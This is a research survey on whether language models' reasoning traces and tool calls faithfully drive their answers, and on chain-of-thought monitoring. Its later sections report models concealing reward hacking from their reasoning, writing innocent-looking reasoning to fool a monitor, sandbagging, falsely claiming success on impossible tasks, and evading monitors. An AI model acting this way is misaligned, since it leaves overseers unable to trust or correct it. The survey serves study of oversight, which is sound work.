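| Wilson mazes, no trace | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

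Traces helped greatly, and for the Wilson models it mattered little whether they described the right maze. With random-wall mazes, swapped traces, which described a different maze, were clearly better on familiar mazes and on all four unfamiliar kinds. The advantage also appeared with a second set of starting weights. As expected, the models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace.

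Training on a mix of the two kinds of trace worked less well than training on either alone. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when some of the training traces were swapped and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. One possible explanation, suggested by filler tokens, is that the models used the positions of an irrelevant trace for hidden computation about their own maze, but nobody has decoded those positions to check.

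We can't infer from a network that succeeds with irrelevant traces what another network does with relevant ones, just as we can't infer from JANET what the other gates do in a full LSTM. More direct evidence about the models trained on correct traces comes from how often an invalid trace preceded a correct path. On familiar mazes, this happened in 2.3% of correct answers for the Wilson model and 18.9% for the random-wall model. For a Wilson model trained on fewer examples, the share rose with difficulty, from 12.1% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 48.2% on the hardest, where the model found only 16.2% of the paths.

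These percentages may understate the link between trace and answer. The checker rejects a trace of thousands of tokens for a single error, and the most common error overall was a malformed line. A trace with one such line could still contain nearly everything the model needed for the path. Another kind of error is harder to attribute to strict checking. Across all five kinds of test maze, about half of the Wilson model's traces followed the search rules all the way to the goal, but after about a sixth of these traces, the model wrote a different path from the one the trace had found.

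Further training that rewarded only correct paths could make the traces less valid. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The random-wall model's accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with invalid traces rose from 18.9% to 56.6%. Validity doesn't always fall, since the Wilson model's traces on Wilson mazes stayed about 98% valid as its accuracy rose to 89.6%. The model with swapped Wilson traces reached 99.5% accuracy.

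On familiar mazes, ranking the mazes by the length of the Wilson model's reasoning trace gave almost the same order as ranking them by the length of the A* search (a rank correlation of 0.98). On random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02. People who take a long trace as a sign that a problem needed a lot of work can therefore be wrong.

### From small models to large ones

Results from small models trained from scratch show what a transformer can learn to do. They are a poor guide to what a large language model has learned, and can overstate or understate it. Pfau and colleagues' small transformer needed special demonstrations before it could use filler tokens, but the much larger models of 2025 and 2026 often use them without such demonstrations.

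Valmeekam and colleagues tested their result on a pretrained language model, Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written as English sentences. They consider the outcome largely consistent with their earlier results, because training with swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training without traces raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing. On depth-first mazes, the model trained with correct traces found 99.3% of the paths, compared with 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with none. On drunkard's-walk mazes, the model trained without traces did best, at 61.5%, compared with 53.4% with correct traces and 38.1% with swapped traces.

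The small-model finding that irrelevant traces help as much as relevant ones therefore did not carry over even to this moderately large model. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen may already have learned to solve mazes, which would leave little for any trace to add. A pretrained model has also read much text in which conclusions follow from what comes before, and it may have learned to use written steps in a way that a network starting from random weights has not. To find out whether a given large model uses the content of its scratchpad, one has to change that content and see whether the answer changes.

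### Editing rubrics, checklists, queries and execution traces

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, did this with 12 models from four families, ranging from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Ordinary reasoning text is hard to edit cleanly, because it's often unclear what answer an altered sentence should lead to. Somov and colleagues therefore had the models fill in a structure from which a fixed rule gives exactly one answer. They used four benchmarks:

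- In RiceChem, the model marks each item of a rubric true or false for a student's chemistry answer, and the grade is the number of true items.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no sub-questions about a claim, and the answers determine whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted".
- In TabFact, it writes a formal query that tests a statement against a table, and running the query gives true or false.
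- In CRUXEval, it lists the values of a short program's variables line by line, and the last values determine the output.

The researchers then edited the structure and put it at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to write the answer. The original question remained in the model's context. If the model's structure had been correct, they changed it to imply a different answer, and if it had been wrong, they replaced it with the correct one.

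Let m be the structure that the model wrote and y its answer, and let m* be the edited structure and y* the new answer. C is the fixed rule that turns a structure into an answer, N is the number of examples, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The two measures are

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*]

F_ID is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches its own structure. F_Strong is the share in which the original answer matches the model's own structure and the new answer matches the edited structure.

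In one RiceChem example, a student had explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. Somov and colleagues changed one of the seven to false, and the model correctly lowered the grade to 6. This case counts towards both F_ID and F_Strong. If the model had repeated its 7, the case would have counted only towards F_ID. For another student, the same model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. After the researchers corrected the rubric to two true items, the model gave the right grade, 2. That case still doesn't count towards F_Strong, because the model's first grade did not match its first rubric.

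Somov and colleagues report an average difference between F_ID and F_Strong of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks. That range matches their results for individual models only if the largest model is left out. The table shows averages over all twelve models, as rounded percentages.

| Benchmark | Answer matches own structure (F_ID) | Answer matches edited structure | Both (F_Strong) | F_ID minus F_Strong | Own minus edited |
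|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 | 58 | 46 | 18 | 6 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 55 | 46 | 24 | 15 |
| TabFact | 29 | 48 | 22 | 7 | −19 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 30 | 23 | 24 | 16 |

Somov and colleagues conclude that the structures influence the answers but are not a dependable basis for them. This seems right, though the difference between F_ID and F_Strong is not a good measure of how often a model bypasses its structure. F_Strong can never exceed F_ID, because it adds a second condition to the first. Suppose a model always uses its rubric but adds up the items correctly only 80% of the time, at random. F_ID would be 80% and F_Strong would be 64% (80% of 80%), a gap of 16 points even though the model never bypassed its rubric.

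The last column avoids this problem by directly comparing answers before and after the edit. It shows a much smaller drop on RiceChem, similar-sized drops on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, and a large rise on TabFact. On TabFact, the models followed an edited query more often than one they wrote themselves, so the positive gap there is not evidence that editing weakened the link between query and answer.

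### Miscalculation or bypass

For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the effect of editing the scratchpad depended on the task. Its chemistry grades matched its own rubrics 83% of the time and the edited rubrics equally often. On CRUXEval, its answers matched its own traces 74% of the time and the edited ones only 17%. This is probably because the model can run a short program without the trace but has no comparable shortcut for the chemistry grades. Without a rubric to fill in, the other models got only 27% of those grades right on average, compared with 82% of the AVeriTeC verdicts.

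Miscalculation can't easily explain the CRUXEval result. One of the example programs adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. Somov and colleagues changed the 4 in the trace to 7, which makes the expected answer 14. Doubling 7 is hardly more difficult than doubling 4. Larger Qwen models also tended to match their own traces more often than smaller ones did, but not the edited traces. If the trouble were arithmetic, one would expect larger models to match the edited traces more often too.

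A model that answers 8 in this example gives the program's correct output. The standard prompt includes nothing about possible edits to the trace, so ignoring a false line may be better for someone who wants the correct output. But the trace did not determine the answer, so someone who edits a trace to steer the model will not get the result they expect.

Somov and colleagues found that, for most models, false edits to a correct structure changed the answer more reliably than corrections to a wrong one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models rejected edits mainly because the edits were false. However, the two groups are not fully comparable, because corrections applied only where the model had got the structure wrong, and those questions were probably harder.

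To prevent miscalculation, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the structure to an external tool, which applied the rule and returned the answer. The difference between F_ID and F_Strong then fell below 3 points in most cases. On RiceChem, it was still 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B, apparently because these two small models struggled to write a correct tool call.

Somov and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap is largely a matter of computation, although for CRUXEval they call it "active bypass". The tool condition can't decide between the two, because it removes both at once. The tool does the arithmetic, and its result counts as the model's answer, so the model has no opportunity to substitute an answer of its own. What remains is mostly a test of whether the model copies the structure correctly into the tool call. (In ordinary use a model can also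 ignore what a tool returns, which is a separate problem.)

The tool works well for someone who wants the structure to control the outcome, whichever explanation is right. But it can reduce accuracy, because mistakes in the structure now carry over into the answer. Average accuracy with the tool fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, and hardly changed on RiceChem. Some of the loss may come from malformed tool calls. Concept bottleneck models involved a similar trade-off between control and accuracy.

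### Stronger prompts and preference training

Somov and colleagues also tried telling the models to follow the structure if it conflicted with the question, and warned them that someone might have altered it. In a stronger prompt, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The effects were inconsistent. With the stronger prompt, Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Llama-3.1 8B's fell from 27% to 17% on RiceChem and rose from 26% to 35% on AVeriTeC.

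On AVeriTeC, the stronger prompt raised F_Strong from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B, which is more than Somov and colleagues suggest when they conclude that prompting gives only limited improvements. The larger Qwen3-235B, however, fell from 10% to 1%. Its accuracy dropped to zero on a question with two possible verdicts, so it had probably stopped answering in the required format.

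Training had a larger effect than prompting, at least for one of the two models tested. Somov and colleagues used *direct preference optimization*, which adjusts a model's weights to favour one response over the other in each pair. The preferred response followed the edited structure, and the other kept the original answer. Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem, from 19% to 26% on TabFact and from 30% to 37% on CRUXEval. Llama-3.1 8B gained 12 points on CRUXEval, but its results there varied widely between training runs. It gained 3 points or less elsewhere.

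On AVeriTeC, the training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and the share of verdicts that matched the model's own checklist from 72% to 93%. But it did not achieve its purpose of making the verdicts more likely to change when someone edited a checklist, and F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%. A user who compared only the checklists with the verdicts would have seen a large improvement and missed this failure.

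## Reasoning text as a signal for oversight, 2025 to 2026

Editing a model's written steps tests whether its answer depends on them, but an observer can use those steps to catch cheating even without that dependence. If a model writes that it will hardcode the expected results of a test and then does so, the sentence is a useful warning whether or not it caused the cheating. *Monitorability*, a weaker property than dependence, is how well an observer, or *monitor*, can predict some aspect of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought or other visible signals. The monitor is usually another language model.

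Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, argue that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness. A later post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this with long multiplication. A model may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its text is then an incomplete account of the computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. A faithful account in French, however, doesn't help a monitor that can't read French, so monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model.

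### Why hard tasks should leave a trace

In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues described chain-of-thought monitorability as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They argued that a transformer can take only so many dependent steps without writing, so a model planning something both difficult and harmful would have to write down part of the plan. They proposed monitoring as one layer of oversight among several, and called the opportunity fragile because training could teach a model to keep such plans out of its text.

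Some evidence supports the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites results from the MonitorBench benchmark. Monitors did worse when the prompt had an added cue that mainly affected the final answer than when it had an added condition that the model had to work into its reasoning. But the argument doesn't cover misbehaviour that requires no reasoning, such as falsely reporting that a task is finished.

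### A condition that is necessary but not sufficient

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, asked what the text must contain for monitoring to work at all. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning text, O the output, and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as cheating on a test. They prove that the text can help only if

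I(Z; O | X) > 0

where I is mutual information. In plain words, someone who has already read the prompt must be able to predict the output better after reading the reasoning too. This is necessary because Y is a property of the output. If the text adds nothing to what the prompt reveals about the output, it adds nothing about Y either.

Meeting the condition isn't enough, because the text may be informative about the wrong aspect of the output. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four programs. Each uses either a loop or recursion, and each either solves the problem or hardcodes the answers. If the reasoning reveals only whether the program will use a loop, it halves the number of possibilities, and I(Z; O | X) is 1 bit. The monitor's chance of recognizing a hardcoded program is still 50%. Anwar and colleagues express this by splitting the information in two:

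I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Only I(Y; Z | X) helps the monitor. In the example, this term is 0 and the other term accounts for the whole bit. Adding the reasoning to the prompt can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y; Z | X)). If I(Y; Z | X) is 0.01, measured in natural logarithms, even a perfect monitor would gain no more than about 14 percentage points.

This weakens the argument from hard tasks. A model that can't solve a problem without writing must put information about its output into the text, but that information may all concern the solution rather than the cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, a paper from October 2026, makes the same point in its title. The presence of information about the output also doesn't show that the text is faithful, because a justification written after the fact contains such information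 too, as does text that merely includes parts of the answer.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways that real monitors also fall short of a perfect one. In an *information gap*, the monitor misjudges which output the text will lead to, as it would if the text were in a private code. In *elicitation error*, the monitor misjudges whether an output has the property it is checking for, as when a plausible excuse distracts it. They expect elicitation error to be the more common problem with current models.

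### OpenAI's three kinds of test

Guan and colleagues built a set of 13 evaluations, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presented that December. They fall into three groups.

*Intervention* tests change one thing in the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the model's behaviour. Suppose a model chooses option D on 25% of its attempts at a question, and on 85% after the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours D. The hint must account for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. Because nobody can tell which individual answers these are, a monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the D answers. This threshold can be too low. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise chooses D at the original 25% rate, the hint causes 94% of the D answers, and a monitor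 could miss a quarter of those and still get the maximum score.

*Process* tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travels and how long it lives. Experts listed three routes to the answer, each using particular results from relativity. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor has to find that route in the reasoning text.

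*Outcome-property* tests use behaviour that can be identified from the result. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes the task's tests, the model must have cheated. The monitor has to detect the cheating from what the model wrote or did.

For outcome-property tests, the score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues rejected F1 because it depends on how common the behaviour is. If a model cheats 90% of the time, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95, but its g-mean² is 0. (Intervention tests use an adjusted version of the formula, and process tests count only the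 TPR, because a wrong answer may still come from the right theorem.)

### What the monitors could see

Guan and colleagues compared monitors that saw only a model's actions (its tool calls, their results and the final answer) with monitors that saw only its reasoning. The reasoning was much more useful, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was relatively easy to monitor from its actions but had the least informative reasoning of the models tested. Every monitor was an OpenAI model, which may have given OpenAI's models an advantage.

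Monitoring had two notable weak spots. In one test, models judged whether an anecdote's author had behaved badly, and some prompts added the user's own opinion or presented the user as the author. Monitors were very poor at detecting when this had swayed the verdict. In another test, a missing image or broken tools made the task impossible, and some models reported success anyway. Guan and colleagues found reasoning there with no sign of the lie. In the other outcome-property tests, the misses they examined seemed to come from wrong labels. A false report of success takes no planning, so these results fit the limit of the argument from hard tasks.

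Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A small model with a long chain of thought could nearly match the performance of a larger model with a short one and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped monitors, and it helped more when they could read the model's reasoning about the question rather than only its reply.

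Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability through two of OpenAI's large *reinforcement learning* runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. This stage of training rewards a model for good final results, and it might reduce monitorability because it need not reward the reasoning text for being informative. Monitorability rose at first and then stayed fairly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. It mostly followed the length of the reasoning. Guan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning does not meaningfully reduce monitorability at this scale, but they studied only two runs.

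A statistical artefact made monitors seem to get worse at detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, as training went on. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the remaining "cases" were mostly ordinary mistakes. In the 2026 version, Guan and colleagues use some of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the rest to score the monitor. With this correction, too few valid questions remained late in training to report a score.

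### GPT-6 Astra

With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", in a passage quoted by *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning, so the argument that models must write out their reasoning on hard tasks applies to fewer of them. According to the news site Forkast, Astra uses *recurrent depth*, a design that makes its reasoning text much less legible.

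OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that earlier models were poor at shaping their reasoning text on request. This does not hold for Astra. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for such control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A model's behavior can therefore improve on its predecessor's even as its reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring that behavior.

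### Hints that appear only in the reasoning

Many users see a model's answer but not its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how much they miss. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints of six kinds, such as a professor's opinion, a leaked answer or an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

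| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have found the hint mentioned in about 33% of these cases, compared with 88% for someone reading the reasoning. The gap varied by model. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word, although 93.0% of its reasoning texts did. The results also varied by the kind of hint. Models mentioned a professor's opinion in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, but they mentioned improperly obtained information only in the reasoning 62.7% of the time.

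These figures measure whether keywords were present, not whether the model was honest. The keyword list included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a discussion of the question itself, and the search missed paraphrases such as a remark that the user seems knowledgeable. A brief answer also has little room to explain how the model reached it, so leaving out the hint isn't necessarily concealment.

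Young counted a case as influenced whenever the wrong answer matched the hint. Some models would have chosen that answer anyway, a problem that OpenAI's comparison with an unhinted prompt addresses. The 11.8% with no mention in either place may therefore include paraphrases and coincidences as well as influence the model never stated, so it doesn't measure the share of hidden influence that a careful monitor would miss.

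### Penalties that teach a model to leave things out

In Young's cases, the reasoning was the more revealing of the two texts, but training can change that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Such shortcuts are a form of *reward hacking*, or earning the reward without doing the task properly. Because reasoning that discussed a shortcut could be penalized, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

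Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, the model discussed shortcuts less openly, with hacking-related terms becoming 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

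If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled, while the number with some mention fell by only about a tenth. A monitor would still have found a trace of most hacks. But anyone who judged the training by how often the model discussed cheating would have seen a large improvement while the cheating increased. Intermediate supervision brought several of the components described earlier closer to their intended meaning. Here the training also scored the component's own content, the reasoning text, but it rewarded the model for leaving out mentions of cheating.

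Guan and colleagues had deliberately produced a milder version. They trained a model the size of o4-mini with a penalty for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking, and monitorability fell slightly in one of the 13 evaluations. They suspect the topics rarely came up during training, so the penalty seldom applied. In another run, they rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. The model first wrote much less, and later sometimes wrote only a filler word such as "Weasel".

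Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can produce reasoning that only looks innocent. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on hard mathematics problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number as correct. They also rewarded the model when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. The model learned to write what looked like a genuine solution and then give a negative number.

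Developers can cause similar problems without scoring the content of the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on models trained with a *KL penalty*, a common way to keep a model close to its earlier version. The models learned to hack while their reasoning described actually solving the problem, probably because the earlier version seldom wrote about hacking and the penalty therefore discouraged such text. Anwar and colleagues also observed reasoning that obscured the model's behaviour when training put no pressure on what the reasoning said.

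### Training for monitorability

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to reverse such damage. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. The model writes n pairs of reasoning and output for the same prompt, and the reward for reasoning z and output o is

r = (1/|o|)·[log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n)·Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

where |o| is the length of the output and p(o | x, z) is the probability the model gives that output after prompt x and reasoning z. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other reasoning texts. The average is 0.3, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 after all four, the reward would be 0, because it would make no difference which text the model had written.

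A model could also earn this reward by using a private code, such as writing "blue" before every hardcoded program. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. They also cap the reward for texts that are already informative, so that training concentrates on less informative ones. The method needs no examples of misbehaviour and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

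In their first test, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, then tried to restore what that training had removed. Another model scored the reasoning for completeness and legibility on a scale from 0 to 4. The first round of training lowered the combined score on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training recovered 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the drop.

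In the second test, Anwar and colleagues started with a small coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor. They retrained it with and without the penalty on changed outputs. The last column of the table shows the values OpenAI's formula gives for their results.

| Model | Hacks flagged | False alarms | TPR × TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
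| Repaired, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| Repaired, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded length until the texts were about as long, the monitor flagged only 3.9% of hacks. The version with the penalty also had the highest share of programs that passed the hidden tests, at 48.6%. This training can make a model more monitorable by getting it to reveal what it does or by changing its behaviour, and Anwar and colleagues accept either.

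OpenAI's formula gives a better score to the version without the penalty, but a team that has to investigate every alarm might prefer the version with it. If 100 of 10,000 programs contained hacks, the monitor would catch about 55 of them without the penalty and raise almost 2,000 false alarms. With the penalty, it would catch about 37 and raise fewer than 400 false alarms. The reward makes the reasoning text more informative about the output as a whole, but the text may still not reveal the cheating.

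## Tool calls and citations as records of evidence, 2024 to 2026

A model writes its own chain of thought, but another program keeps the record of its tool calls. An *agent* is a language model that acts through software. It requests a web search or a calculation, the surrounding program carries it out, and a *tool log* stores the request and the output. A correctly kept log shows that the call happened and what it returned. It can't show that the model used the output to reach its answer, as a reader might assume, because the model may have already known the answer or ignored the result.

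The log is still better evidence than the model's own account. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, describes two small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, that completed no valid tool calls on tasks that needed them. Some of their answers nevertheless used "Per" followed by a tool's name and gave plausible values. (For mistral-7b, the testing software may have failed to recognize some requests.)

### Answers that did not need the tool

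Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images. Both write short programs that edit the picture or calculate something, and the result goes back to the model. In one case, an agent was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of. It wrote a program that only displayed the original picture again, then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first attempt.

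Guo and colleagues reran the same agents with an instruction not to write code. The table sorts the questions on which each agent originally called a tool, about 28,000 for DeepEyesV2 and 800 for Thyme.

| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the tool | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without the tool | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with the tool | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without the tool | 9.4% | 4.0% |

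The tool seemed to correct about as many answers as it made wrong. Some of those changes may not have come from the tool, since changing the prompt can also make wrong answers right and right answers wrong. Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model without tool use. At least one of the two tool-free versions solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 had solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme had.

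These comparisons show that the agents rarely needed their tools, but not whether they used a tool's output once they had it. To test that, Guo and colleagues edited the records of finished runs and had the agents answer again. On real-world images, when they blanked the output but kept the call, DeepEyesV2 was right or wrong as it had been in the original run 90.0% of the time. When they kept the output but deleted the call, the figure was 82.8%, almost the same as with tools forbidden (82.9%). Having written a call apparently affected this agent's results more than what the call returned. Thyme showed a very slight difference in the opposite direction, but it had called a tool on only 255 of these questions, compared with 2,195 for DeepEyesV2, so most of its runs contained nothing to edit.

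Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, measured the effect of individual tool calls within a run. Their agent, built on the model Qwen3-VL-30B, could use tools such as text recognition and object detection. They made it choose an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The choice stayed the same after 78.3% of calls, went from wrong to right after 11.8%, and went from right to wrong after 9.9%. Even when the choice stayed the same, the tool's output may have had an effect by confirming a doubtful answer or helping at a later step.

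Some of the damage came from faulty tools. Liu and colleagues had another model check a sample of tool outputs against the images. In 309 cases the output was wrong and the agent's earlier choice was right, and in 43 of these (13.9%) the agent switched to a wrong answer. They treat this as a rough estimate because two runs of the checking model disagreed on 35% of the sample. False reports that directly contradicted the answer had a much larger effect. The agent gave an average probability of 0.993 that an object was visible after a true report that a detector had found it, but only 0.142 after a false report that the detector had found nothing. A prompt to distrust such reports raised the lower average only to 0.461. Wrong outputs in ordinary runs probably contradict the answer less directly than these false reports did.

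One remedy for unnecessary tool calls is a small classifier that reads the run so far and decides whether a proposed call should go ahead. It cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02, and token use to between 64% and 69% of the original, with little change in accuracy. Such decisions could also be based on the model's hidden states. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read from these states whether the model needs a tool, even when the model doesn't act on this.

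### Changing what the tool returns

ToolFailBench tests reliance more directly, because using the tool and relying on memory lead to different answers. In 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, a mock tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember. Another 250 tasks offer the same tools but don't require any. A fixed set of rules and two language models classified each response by majority vote. The table shows results for six of the 19 models. The first four columns of figures are shares of the 750 tasks, and the last is a share of the 250.

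| Model | Used the output correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented output | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
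| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

"Invented output" means that the model called the tool and then added details that the tool had not returned. Skipping the call was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, and it is immediately visible in a log. To judge a call that does appear in the log, a reader needs to know how often the model ignores the result after making a call. That rate works out to about 2% for Grok-4.3 and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B, so a logged call is good evidence that Grok-4.3 used the result but poor evidence that Llama-3.1-8B did.

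Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate of ignored results also differed by subject: it was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that share prices and similar figures the models remember compete with the value the tool returns. Both rates come from the fixed rules alone, which can misclassify a paraphrase as an ignored result.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let 14 models call real tools and replaced the relevant part of each output with a plausible falsehood. This is close to an editing test, since a model that repeats the falsehood either took it from the tool or produced it by coincidence. The models repeated it in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with summaries from another language model, and 35.5% with a program that runs code. On questions they had answered correctly without a tool, the rates were still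 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

This limits the conclusions that the results of Guo and colleagues can support. An agent that could have answered unaided may still take its answer from the tool, so success without the tool is poor evidence that the tool's output had no effect. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the distinction between needing an output and using it applies to both.

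The reasoning text was not a reliable guide either. Yang and colleagues found traces in which a model questioned the tool's output, mentioned the correct value, and then gave the user the false one without a warning. When prompted to verify the output, the models repeated fewer falsehoods with all three tools and lost little accuracy when the output was correct. Larger models generally repeated fewer falsehoods, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite trend for agents that could consult a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions about items in a network. The agents tended to repeat its prediction instead of weighing it, and agents built on stronger models did so more.

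An available tool can affect a model's response even if the model never calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compared responses to the same questions with and without an unnecessary tool available. Across six models, the share of questions answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Most of its logs would therefore have contained no tool call.

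### Output that the agent never opened

Many agent programs save a long tool output to a file instead of putting it in the model's context. The log records that the tool produced a report, but the agent may never open it. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, tested this with 158 multiple-choice questions and PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. When the agents received only a table of contents and had to open the report themselves, GPT-5.2 saw no part of the report in 60.3% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53.0%, GPT-5.4 in 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10.5%.

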